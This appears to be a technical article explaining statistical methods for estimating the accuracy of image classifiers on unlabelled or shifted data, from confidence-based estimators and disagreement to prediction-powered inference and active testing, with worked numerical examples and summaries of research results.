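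A second model is more useful if it has different information from the first. In experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, giving networks different views of the same three-dimensional digit reduced the correlation between their errors more efficiently than changing the networks did, though the errors were still far from independent. A tester can measure how many errors two models share on a labelled sample, but Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving they share almost none can take about as many labelled images as testing the combined system directly.

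## Can accuracy on a whole unlabelled set be estimated?

A signal that can't be used to tell which predictions are wrong may still show how many are. An extreme case is the earlier model that reports a confidence of 0.9 for every image and is right on 90% of them. Its confidence is the same for right and wrong predictions, but the average equals its accuracy.

Misses and false alarms can also be corrected for in a total. If a surrogate flags a share d of the wrong predictions and a share f of the correct ones, and the error rate is e, it flags s = de + f(1 − e) of all images. Solving for e gives

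$$e = \frac{s - f}{d - f}$$

The formula works only if d and f stay the same as on the labelled images. The surrogate in the first table had d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, and flagged 13.5% of the images. The formula gives 0.035/0.7, or 5%, which is the true error rate. If snow raises f to 0.15 without the tester knowing, the surrogate flags 18.25% of the images and the formula gives 11.8%, although the true error rate is still 5%.

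### The same images in two different worlds

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) showed that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. An estimator has only the new images, the model's outputs on them and some older labelled data. If two cases match on all of these and differ only in the correct answers for the new images, the estimator returns the same number for both. When the true accuracies differ, that number must be wrong in at least one case.

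Neither world has to be strange. Take an invented set of 1,000 labelled pet photographs:

| | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 450 | 50 |
| Dogs | 200 | 300 |

A crude model answers "cat" for every indoor picture and "dog" for every outdoor one, and is right on 75% of the original pictures. A new, unlabelled set has 850 indoor pictures and 150 outdoor ones. If people took more pictures indoors because it was winter, and the share of cats among indoor pictures and among outdoor ones is the same as before, the model is right on 72% of the new set. If the pictures instead come from a forum for cat owners, with 900 cats and 100 dogs, and cats and dogs are each indoors as often as before, the split between indoor and outdoor pictures is the same, but the model is right on 87%.

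The winter explanation is an example of covariate shift, where the images change but a given image is as likely as before to belong to each class. The forum is an example of label shift, where the class frequencies change but each class looks the same as before. The model's average confidence on the new set is 72% in both cases. If its confidence was calibrated on the original photographs, 72% is a correct estimate of accuracy only under covariate shift.

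Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured what a wrong assumption costs. Their data were customer records rather than images, and the model predicted who would cancel a music subscription. In one simulation users really became less active. In another, a database fault set the recorded activity to zero for half of the rows. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled records that resemble the new ones, which suits a real change in the customers. Optimal transport, as used here, matches new records to old ones and carries the old labels over, which suits a fault in the recording. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

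| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only on the cause it was built for. When both causes were present, assuming that nothing had changed would have worked better. The same problem arises with camera images, since a run of dark images can result from nightfall or a dirty lens.

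### Estimates from confidence

The simplest estimator is the average confidence over the n new images:

$$\hat A_{\text{AC}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j p_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability the model gives to class j for image i. It tends to come out too high under distribution shift because networks stay confident on unfamiliar inputs. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, link the overestimate to a gap between how often the model predicts each class and how often that class really occurs.

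A common correction, difference of confidences, takes the accuracy on labelled validation images and subtracts the drop in average confidence from those images to the new ones. Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC) instead. The tester picks a cut-off t so that the share of validation images with confidence above t equals the validation accuracy. The estimated accuracy on the new set is the share of its images with confidence above t.

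Here is a small example with ten images in each set:

| Set | Confidences | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.80, 0.65, 0.57 | 0.87 |
| New | 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.91, 0.84, 0.76, 0.68, 0.62, 0.55, 0.51 | 0.78 |

Suppose the model is wrong on two of the ten validation images, those with confidences 0.97 and 0.65, so its accuracy is 80%. ATC sets the cut-off at 0.7, because eight of the ten images lie above it. This cut-off counts one wrong prediction as right and one right prediction as wrong, so the total still matches the accuracy. Six of the ten new images lie above 0.7, so ATC estimates 60%. Average confidence on the new images gives an estimate of 78%. Difference of confidences subtracts the drop in average confidence, from 87% to 78%, from the validation accuracy and estimates 71%. Without labels for the new images, we can't tell which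 of the three estimates is closest.

The estimate also depends on which cut-off is chosen: any value from 0.65 to just under 0.80 fits these ten validation images, and the resulting estimates range from 50% to 70%. With thousands of validation images this range nearly disappears, but the estimate still relies on the assumption behind the cut-off.

Garg and colleagues found ATC more accurate than earlier estimators, especially when it used entropy instead of the highest probability. It did worse as the shift grew, and it was particularly weak on new subpopulations, such as when a model that learned "dog" from terriers and spaniels has to recognise huskies.

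Dropout can replace softmax confidence. *Aries* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) runs 50 dropout passes per image, counts how many agree on the most common class, and sorts the images into buckets by this count. It assumes that accuracy within each bucket stays the same on new data. In a simplified version of the paper's example, accuracy on the labelled images is 60%, 70% and 80% in three buckets. If 300, 400 and 500 new images fall into these buckets, the estimated accuracy is (180 + 280 + 400)/1,200, or 71.7%.

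Aries makes a second estimate from the share of images in the top bucket. Here that share falls from 44.4% to 41.7%, so Aries lowers the original accuracy of 72.2% in the same proportion, to 67.7%. It reports the average of the two estimates, 69.7%, because in practice one tends to be too high and the other too low.

On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, the estimated accuracy differed from the true accuracy by between 0.03 and 2.6 percentage points. This was a mild test, because the new sets were copies of the test images under 13 kinds of transformation, such as added brightness, and so had the same subjects and class frequencies as the originals.

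### Disagreement between two training runs

Two copies of a network can be trained on the same data, differing only in their random starting weights or the order of the images. The share of new images on which they disagree is close to their error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) reported this in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, using house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement, so 10% disagreement meant an error rate of roughly 10–13%.

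This is surprising because two networks that are each wrong on 10% of images could disagree on anything from 0% to 20% of them. The explanation in the paper is calibration. For a group of similar images, let $q_k$ be the share of training runs that choose class k, and $r_k$ the share of the images that really belong to it. Then

$$\text{disagreement} = 1 - \sum_k q_k^2, \qquad \text{expected error} = 1 - \sum_k q_k r_k$$

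and the two are equal if $q_k = r_k$ for every class. Suppose 80% of runs say "cat" and 20% say "dog". Two random runs disagree with probability 1 − (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.32. If 80% of these images are cats, a random run is also wrong with probability 0.32. If a shift leaves the votes as they are but only 60% of the images are cats, the error rises to 0.44 and the disagreement stays at 0.32.

In the earlier two-class example of correlated errors, where each model was wrong on 5% of images, disagreement would equal the error rate at a correlation of about 0.47. The method therefore works only if the two runs share some mistakes, but not too many, and the number they share can't be measured without labels.

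Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the theorem is close to a restatement of its own assumption. Disagreement in the theorem is the error rate that the ensemble's own probabilities predict, and the calibration it requires means that these probabilities are right. The same result holds for the softmax output of a single network. They also call the approach circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels for that data, and a tester who has those labels can measure accuracy directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version.

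Assuming that calibration carries over doesn't work either. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds downsized ImageNet images of the same ten classes. On both sets, calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Even so, the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement. The regularity that Jiang and colleagues found is therefore real, but calibration doesn't seem to explain it fully.

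Jiang and colleagues also tested larger shifts by training networks on one style of image (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and testing them on the other styles, with the same seven classes throughout. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched the error except in the shifts from photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches and sketches to photographs. A tester running a photograph-trained network on unlabelled sketches could not tell that disagreement was a poor estimate of the error.

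### Invariance and dispersion

A flip rate gives only a lower bound on the average error, but it can still correlate with accuracy. Effective invariance, a score that Weijian Deng and colleagues proposed in 2022, also takes confidence into account. If the model predicts the same class for an image and its transformed copy, with confidences p and p′, the image scores √(pp′). If the prediction flips, it scores 0. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 on the same class give 0.6. The researchers found that the average score correlated strongly with accuracy across many ImageNet models. Like the flip rate, it can't be used to detect a classifier that labels every image "cat".

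Dispersion measures deal with exactly that classifier. They check whether the predictions spread over all the classes, since a model confused by a shift often puts most images into a few of them. One version uses features. It groups the images by predicted class and measures how far apart the group centres lie. Others use only the predicted probabilities. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 scores and found the nuclear norm the most reliable. Put the class probabilities for n images and k classes into a matrix P with one row per image. The score is then

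$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\cdot n}}$$

where $\lVert P\rVert_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is large when the rows are confident and point in different directions. For four images and two classes, the score is 1 if the model is certain of two cats and two dogs. It drops to 0.71 if the model is certain of four cats, and to 0.5 if it gives even odds for every image.

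A score of 0.71 doesn't mean 71% accuracy. To turn scores into accuracies, a tester computes both on many labelled sets, usually corrupted copies of one labelled set, and fits a line. Deng and colleagues measured how well the points fit such a line with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. These are averages over three to five models:

| Test sets | ATC | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.902 | 0.992 |
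| Bird species | 0.761 | 0.989 |
| ImageNet, ordinary corruptions | 0.859 | 0.981 |
| ImageNet, corruptions based on scene depth | 0.985 | 0.975 |

The nuclear norm's advantage is consistency. For ConvNeXt, one of the ImageNet networks, the fit was 0.967 with the nuclear norm and 0.409 with ATC. Separately collected real photographs also fell near the nuclear norm's fitted line, while ATC was inaccurate for sketches and for objects in unusual poses and settings.

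The weakness of the nuclear norm is that it also depends on class frequencies. If a new set contains only cats and the model classifies every one correctly, the nuclear norm is still 0.71. Deng and colleagues tested this by making some ImageNet classes rarer than others. Scores that combine confidence with dispersion stayed reliable while the rarest class was at least 40% as common as the most frequent one, and became less reliable below that. Scores based on dispersion alone did badly at every level of imbalance, but average confidence kept tracking accuracy.

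Object detectors need different scores because they output boxes. In 2024, Yang Yang and colleagues introduced bounding-box stability, which runs the detector again with some of its internal features switched off and measures how much the boxes move. In 2025, Seungju Yoo and colleagues introduced prediction consistency and reliability, which needs only one run. Detectors usually propose many overlapping boxes for an object and keep the best, so this method checks how well the discarded boxes agree with the kept one and how confident the detector is in them. Both methods use labelled sets to relate their scores to the detector's accuracy. Neither accounts for objects for which the detector proposes no box.

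### A separate correction for each class

A single correction for all classes can go wrong when some classes are rare. Suppose a skin-lesion model classifies 900 validation images as benign, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and 100 as malignant, with an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.80. Overall, confidence is 0.92 and accuracy is 0.89, so difference of confidences subtracts 0.03. At a new hospital, the model classifies half the images as malignant. If its confidence and accuracy for each predicted class are unchanged, its average confidence is 0.80 and the overall correction gives an estimate of 0.77. Correcting each predicted class separately gives 0.85, which is the true accuracy.

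MOVAL, a tool that Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, applies this idea to several estimators, including ATC, and averages the results of three of them. It also estimates measures other than accuracy. For segmentation, it estimates the F1 score of a class, which is the same as the Dice overlap, from the calibrated probability $\hat p_i$ that pixel i belongs to the class:

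$$\hat F = \frac{2\sum_{i \in M}\hat p_i}{|M| + \sum_i \hat p_i}$$

where M is the set of pixels the model assigned to the class. If the model marks 100 pixels as rock with a calibrated probability of 0.8 each, and the probabilities of rock elsewhere add up to 20, the estimate is 160/200, or 0.8.

The classification tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with very uneven training classes and artificially corrupted test images, plus skin lesions from seven outside collections. The segmentation tests used MRI scans from other scanners and hospitals, along with altered scans. The table gives the average error of the estimate in percentage points:

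| Task | Measure estimated | Best existing method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Classification | F1 | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| Classification | Precision | 27.3 | 24.1 |
| Heart scans | F1 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Prostate and brain scans | F1 | 16.1 | 7.7 |

The estimates for accuracy and for the heart segmentations are close enough to be useful. The precision estimate is off by 24 points, which makes it nearly useless, and the team advises against relying on it alone. The team also chose a different combination of estimators for each task and measure, which may make the results look better than they are.

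Class-by-class correction helps only partly when class frequencies change. When the test set contained just the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes, it reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points. In the skin-lesion example, a larger share of "malignant" predictions would be correct at a hospital with more malignant cases, so the correction learned on the validation images would no longer fit. The estimate can also be too high when a network misses an object. MOVAL doesn't calibrate the background class, because doing so destabilised the other estimates. If a network confidently labels a whole rock as background, the rock therefore adds almost nothing to the formula, and the estimate stays too high.

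### Help from a foundation model

All of these estimators take their evidence from the tested model or close copies of it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, bring in a model with different training, either CLIP or a similar vision-language model called SigLIP. Their method, FRAP, has three steps:

1. Rescale CLIP's probabilities, which are nearly equal for all classes in raw form, until they match the tested model's as closely as possible over the new set.
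2. For each image, average the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Multiply the tested model's probability for each class by the averaged one and add up the results. Count the prediction as wrong if the sum falls below a cut-off learned from labelled validation images.

Suppose the tested model gives "cat" 0.9 and rescaled CLIP gives it 0.3, with "dog" as the only other class. The weighted average for "cat" is 0.64 and the final score is 0.61. If CLIP had given "cat" 0.7, the final score would be 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.7, only the first prediction, where the two models disagree, would count as an error.

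Across 18 test settings, including corrupted images, satellite pictures and new subpopulations, FRAP's average error was 6.53 percentage points with CLIP and 7.32 with SigLIP. The best existing method, a thresholded form of optimal transport that needs no second model, averaged 6.72. FRAP was the most accurate in six of the 18 settings. Its 0.19-point advantage with CLIP disappears with SigLIP, so the results are weak support for the idea that outside knowledge solves the problem. The rescaling in the first step may partly explain this, because it ties CLIP's confidence to that of the tested model, which the paper notes usually becomes overconfident under shift.

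*Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains an estimator on many reference models whose accuracy is known on many shifted datasets, so that it can predict the accuracy of a model outside that set. A diffusion model generates the shifted images by changing the lighting, materials, camera, background or context, and CLIP removes images that no longer match their class. The method assumes that real shifts resemble the generated ones.

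### Ranking models is a different task

Sometimes a tester only needs to know which of several models is best. An estimator can identify the best model even if all its accuracy estimates are wrong. Suppose three models have true accuracies of 80%, 81% and 82%. Estimates of 90%, 91% and 92% are all ten points too high but put the models in the right order. Estimates of 82%, 81% and 80% are off by at most two points but rank the worst model first.

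Deng and colleagues tested scores on both estimating accuracy and ranking models, and found that the same score could do well at one and badly at the other. Information maximization, which rewards confident predictions spread over many classes, had an R² of 0.990 for accuracy on CIFAR-10. But when it was used to rank models that identify animals in wildlife photographs, where some species are far more common than others, its rank correlation with the true order was −0.19. The nuclear norm had a rank correlation of 0.876 on the same task.

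ATC ranked ImageNet models almost perfectly on a new set of similar photographs, with a correlation of 0.994. That may be largely because it uses each model's accuracy on labelled validation images, and models that do well on those tend to do well on similar pictures. The correlation fell to 0.22 on CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise and to 0.11 on tissue slides from a new hospital. The nuclear norm had correlations of 0.939 on the noisy images and 0.772 on the slides.

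Validation accuracy alone is a strong baseline. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) ranks six models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It uses labelled X-rays from one of three source collections and treats PadChest, a Spanish collection, as the unlabelled target. The method takes a group of target images to which the model gives similar probabilities and assumes they are all healthy. It trains a small classifier on these images and known pneumonia cases, then tests it on held-out source images. It then repeats the process, assuming that the whole group has pneumonia and using known healthy cases instead. If the classifier does much better under one assumption than the other, the group probably consists mostly of one class, which suggests that the model separates the classes well.

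For models with a small classifier trained on the source data, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.943 for all three sources. Ranking by performance on held-out source images gave 1.000, 0.829 and 0.943. With six models, 0.943 means one neighbouring pair is swapped, so these differences amount to a few swaps. For models without such training, ranking by source performance was better for two of the three sources.

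The label-free ranking had a clearer advantage when few held-out labels were available. With 50 labels, its average correlation was higher for all three sources, for example 0.88 against 0.71 for the smallest source. But the experiment reduced only the held-out labels, and the method could still use all the source training data. Larrea and colleagues also sampled PadChest so that pneumonia was as common there as in the source. This requires target labels, which a hospital in this position wouldn't have, and it doesn't show how well the ranking works when the disease is rarer or more common. The score also ignores which of the two pretences gave the better result, so a model that reversed "healthy" and "pneumonia" could rank near the top.

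### Which shifts break which estimator

Each estimator depends on some relationship that held on labelled data and has to hold on the new images too:

| Estimator | What has to stay true | A shift that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Confidence matches accuracy | Unfamiliar images on which the model stays confident |
| ATC | The share of images above the cut-off matches accuracy | New subpopulations |
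| Disagreement | Training runs share as many mistakes as before | A change of style that misleads every run in the same way |
| Invariance | Stable predictions are about as accurate as before | A misleading background that the transformation leaves in place |
| Dispersion | Classes are mixed about as evenly as in the sets used to fit the line | A set dominated by a few classes |
| Class-by-class confidence | Each predicted class is as reliable as before at a given confidence | Large changes in class frequencies, or a new definition of a class |
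| Foundation model | It makes different mistakes from the tested model | Specialised images that neither model has learned to read |

All of these methods have trouble with new classes. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier is right on 90% of cats and dogs, with an average confidence of 0.9, and one image in ten now shows a horse. Every prediction for a horse is wrong, so accuracy falls to 81%. If the model's average confidence on horses is 0.8, the average over the whole set gives an estimate of 89%. In FRAP, CLIP wouldn't correct this, because it also chooses only between "cat" and "dog". Deng and colleagues and the FRAP team both assume that the classes stay the same, so the low errors they report don't apply to a camera that may photograph new classes.

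## How many labels are still needed to trust a surrogate?

All label-free accuracy estimates rest on assumptions that testers can check only with labels. A few hundred labels can help a lot, but how much depends on which images testers choose to label.

### Labelling the images that pass

A tester who labels only the flagged images can measure the surrogate's precision but not its detection rate, the share of all errors that it flags. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, the tester labels all 135 flagged images and finds 40 errors, so precision is 30%. But the 865 passed images could contain 10 errors or 160, which would make the detection rate 80% or 20%.

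A surrogate that flags almost nothing is the hardest to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that judged transaction agents and recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. The paper argues that if such a judge reports no failures, the true failure rate could be anything until people label some cases independently.

The tester therefore has to label a random sample of passed images too. Suppose n of them turn out to contain no errors. If the error rate among all passed images is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit of

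$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If 300 passed images contain no errors, the error rate among passes is below about 1% with 95% confidence. One error in the sample would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to 2.6%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30 and adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm. Thoroughness matters in labelling too, because an annotator who sees the model's answer and agrees at a glance may find no errors. Labelling mistakes can also inflate the count, since an annotator who mislabels 1% of images will create about three apparent misses in 300 passes.

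Finding no errors in a sample of the images a surrogate passes doesn't guarantee a high detection rate. Suppose a surrogate flags only 100 of 10,000 images, and 30 of those are errors. If a check of 300 unflagged images finds no errors, the surrogate could still have missed up to 99 errors among all 9,900 unflagged images, so its detection rate could be as low as 23%.

When a tester labels a larger share of one group than of the other, the counts need weights. Suppose the earlier example is ten times larger, with 10,000 images, of which 1,350 are flagged. The tester labels every flagged image and finds 400 errors, then labels 300 of the 8,650 passed images and finds 3. Each labelled image in the passed group represents about 29, so the 3 errors found there become an estimated 87 missed errors, and the estimated detection rate is 400/487, or 82%. Without the weights it would be 400/403, or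 99%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, uses such weighted counts to measure how well a language model finds reports that mention a pregnancy.

Three errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed errors runs from about 18 to 250, which corresponds to a detection rate between 62% and 96%. If the tester labelled 1,500 passes and found 17 errors, the range would narrow to roughly 72–88%. A few hundred labels can therefore show that errors among passes are rare, but in this example it takes well over a thousand to measure the detection rate to within several points.

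A tester can choose a threshold that keeps the error rate among passes at or below a target, instead of measuring that rate afterwards. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a small labelled set. The method compares each new image's uncertainty with that of the known errors in the labelled set, and accepts as many images as it can while keeping the expected share of errors within the target. If 5% of predictions are wrong, about 50 of 1,000 new images will have wrong predictions. If a threshold passes 18% of the known errors and 900 of the new images, about 0.18 × 50 = 9 of those 900 should be wrong, which just meets a target of 1%.

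Huang and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet and on language tasks. The guarantee applies to the average over many batches, so a single batch can exceed the target. It holds only if the labelled and new images come from the same source.

### Correcting the flagged share

With an estimate of how often the surrogate errs, a tester can turn the share of flagged images, s, into an error rate, using the formula for whole unlabelled sets. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. They usually write it with sensitivity, the share of errors caught, and specificity, the share of correct outputs passed:

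$$e = \frac{s + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the surrogate in the earlier example, sensitivity is 0.8, specificity is 0.9 and the estimate is the correct 5%.

Now suppose the images change so that the model makes its mistakes with higher confidence. The true error rate doubles to 10%, but sensitivity falls to 0.4. The surrogate flags 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 13%, of the images. A tester who still uses the old rates estimates an error rate of 0.03/0.7, or 4.3%, which is lower than the estimate before the change.

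Auditing passed images would expose the problem quickly. About 1.2% of passes were wrong before the shift and 6.9% after it, so a random sample of 100 new passes would contain about seven errors on average instead of one.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that outdated rates distort the estimate more when the formula's denominator is smaller. An error of one percentage point in specificity moves the estimate by roughly 1.4 points when the denominator is 0.7 and by about 5 points when it is 0.2.

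Fiedler's experiments used language models to judge other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge had a denominator of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Applying one set of rates to both models there could make the better one look clearly worse. A tester comparing two versions of a vision network should therefore label outputs from both, even if the images and the surrogate are the same.

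When errors are rare, the formula can fail even without a shift. Suppose the true error rate is 0.1%, sensitivity is 0.8 and specificity is 0.99. If the tester estimates specificity at 0.991, the formula gives an error rate of 0.23%, and at 0.989 it gives a rate below zero. *Counting the Uncounted* describes the same failure for events that occur in about one report in a thousand, where false positives outnumber real cases unless specificity is nearly perfect.

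### Prediction-powered estimation

A safer way to use the same labels is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The tester takes the surrogate's average over all N images, then adds the average gap between truth and surrogate on m randomly chosen labelled ones:

$$\hat e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j - s_j)$$

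Here $s_i$ is 1 if the surrogate flags image i, and $y_j$ is 1 if the prediction for labelled image j is wrong. Suppose the surrogate flags 13.5% of 10,000 images, and people label 500 of them chosen at random. The surrogate flags 66 of those 500, and the model's predictions are wrong for 24 of the 500. The gap is (24 − 66)/500, or −8.4 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 13.5% − 8.4% = 5.1%.

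The estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate is poor. If the surrogate's flag rate is 8 points too high on average, the first term is 8 points too high on average and the second is 8 points too low, so the two biases cancel. This also works after the shift described above, provided the tester labels a new sample of the shifted images. With 50 errors and 65 flags among 500 newly labeled images, the estimate is 13% minus 3 points, or 10%.

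The labelled sample has to be random. If the tester labelled only the 135 flagged images in the first example, the gap would be (40 − 135)/135, or −70 points, and the estimated error rate would be −57%.

A poor surrogate can still make the estimate noisier than the labels would be on their own. To prevent this, the tester can give the surrogate a weight λ:

$$\hat e = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar s_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar s_{\text{labelled}})$$

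where $\bar y$ is the error rate in the labelled sample and the other two terms are the flagged shares. At λ = 0, the tester ignores the surrogate. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, and a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as the labels alone.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the sampling error of each method. The table applies their formulas to an error rate of 5%, with 500 random labels and another 10,000 unlabelled images. It gives standard errors in percentage points, for the surrogate in the example and for a much stronger one:

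| Method | Sensitivity 0.8, specificity 0.9 | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Corrected flagged share | 2.01 | 0.57 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 1.44 | 0.54 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 0.88 | 0.49 |

With the weaker surrogate, the corrected flagged share is twice as noisy as counting the model's errors on the 500 labelled examples. One reason is that those examples include only about 25 errors from which to estimate the surrogate's sensitivity. Prediction-powered estimation is less noisy than the corrected share, and Chen and colleagues prove that this must hold for large samples. However, it needs the right weight (0.27 here) to beat using the labels alone.

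*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses the saving as an effective sample size, the number of labels that would give equally precise results without a surrogate. In the table, 500 labels combined with the stronger surrogate are worth about 1,950. With the weaker one, which catches 80% of errors with a 10% false-alarm rate, they are worth only about 620, a saving of about 120 labels.

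### Sampling more of the suspect images

When a model is accurate, a random sample contains few errors, which is a problem for a tester who also wants failures to study. Labelling a larger share of suspect images finds more errors but biases a plain average of the results. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Active Testing* that images on which a model is uncertain tend to be harder than average, so oversampling them makes the model look worse than it is.

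The remedy is to draw images at random with known, unequal probabilities and then correct for the imbalance with weights. In the example with 1,000 images, suppose each flagged image is four times as likely to be drawn as each passed one. In 100 draws, the tester then finds about 12 errors on average instead of 5. Each error among the flagged images counts as 0.35 and each error among the passed images as 1.4, so the estimated error rate is still 5% on average.

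Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compared eight sampling methods on nine image classifiers. The table shows how many errors three of them found with 200 labels, averaged over three networks per dataset and 30 repetitions. The second and third rows are the same method guided by different scores:

| Selection of images | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
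| Uniformly at random | 15 | 57 | 78 |
| In proportion to 1 − confidence | 70 | 107 | 144 |
| In proportion to distance-based surprise adequacy | 25 | 66 | 97 |
| At random within ten confidence groups | 38 | 79 | 109 |

Selecting by low confidence found almost five times as many errors on digits, where errors were rarest. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the networks were wrong on about 40% of images. Guerriero and colleagues also tested two steering networks. Selecting by likelihood-based surprise adequacy found 33 errors of at least 12.5° in one network and 32 in the other, while random sampling found 18 and 10.

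Confident mistakes can badly distort the estimate. Suppose 1 − confidence averages 0.1, and the model is wrong on an image with a confidence of 0.999. That image is 100 times less likely than average to be sampled, so if it is, it counts as 100 errors. In a sample of 200, it raises the estimated error rate by 50 percentage points. Such outliers were worst for a two-stage method that first chose a group of images and then an image within it, and they were more common on the less accurate networks.

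When the only goal was to estimate accuracy, most of the eight methods did about equally well, and uniform random sampling was often among the best three. Guerriero and colleagues recommend sampling within groups to decide whether to release a network, and sampling in proportion to a suspicion score when the tester also wants failures for retraining.

Active testing goes further by letting the probabilities change after each label. Suppose a tester plans to label M of N images, and r of them are still unlabelled. If the tester picks the next one with probability q, its weight is

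$$v = 1 + \left(\frac{1}{rq} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{r-1}$$

When all remaining images are equally likely, q is 1/r and the weight is 1. Kossen and colleagues show that the ideal is to choose images in proportion to their true loss, which measures how bad each prediction is. The true loss is unknown before labelling, so a second model estimates it. They advise against using the tested model for this, because its estimates would never contradict its own predictions, and found an ensemble to be a robust choice.

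### Active testing with a second set of predictions

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine the two approaches. They use cheap predictions from another model as stand-in labels for every image and compute a stand-in loss. For each image that people then label, they subtract the part of the true loss that the stand-in explains:

$$\ell_i - \lambda(\tilde\ell_i - \tilde R)$$

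where $\ell_i$ is the true loss, $\tilde\ell_i$ the stand-in loss and $\tilde R$ its average over all images. The subtracted part averages zero over the whole set, so it doesn't bias the estimate. What remains varies less if the stand-in is good, and the method chooses images according to this remainder.

With the best λ and the same selection rule, the variance falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the true-loss estimate and the correction. A ρ of 0.5 removes 25% of the variance, and a ρ of 0.9 removes 81%. If the estimate and the correction have similar variances, λ = 1 helps only when ρ is above 0.5, while λ = 0.5 helps whenever ρ is above 0.25.

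The experiments covered image classification on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and predicting numbers from tables, each with 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. On the images, the new method had a lower typical error than random sampling and older active testing, except that with λ = 1 it only matched random sampling on Tiny-ImageNet. Uniform random sampling beat the original form of active testing on both image sets, probably because the second model estimated the losses badly.

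These image tests estimated cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability given to the right class, so the gain for a plain error rate may differ. The classifiers used features from CLIP, and a larger CLIP model supplied the stand-in labels, so shared mistakes may have limited the savings in labels. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) takes a similar approach but updates its predictions as new labels arrive.

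### Kinds of failure that have not appeared yet

An error rate doesn't show whether testing has found every important kind of failure. The Good–Turing method, a classic way to estimate what remains, counts the kinds seen exactly once. If 20 kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 1,000 labelled images, the chance that the next image shows a new kind is about 2%.

Testers usually look at their results as they go and stop when the numbers seem good enough. Each look is another chance to stop on a lucky result, and an ordinary 95% bound allows for only one look. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that stays valid no matter when the tester stops. It works like a series of bets that new kinds of failure have become rare. The bets don't make money on average while such failures are still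 common, so large winnings are strong evidence that they have become rare.

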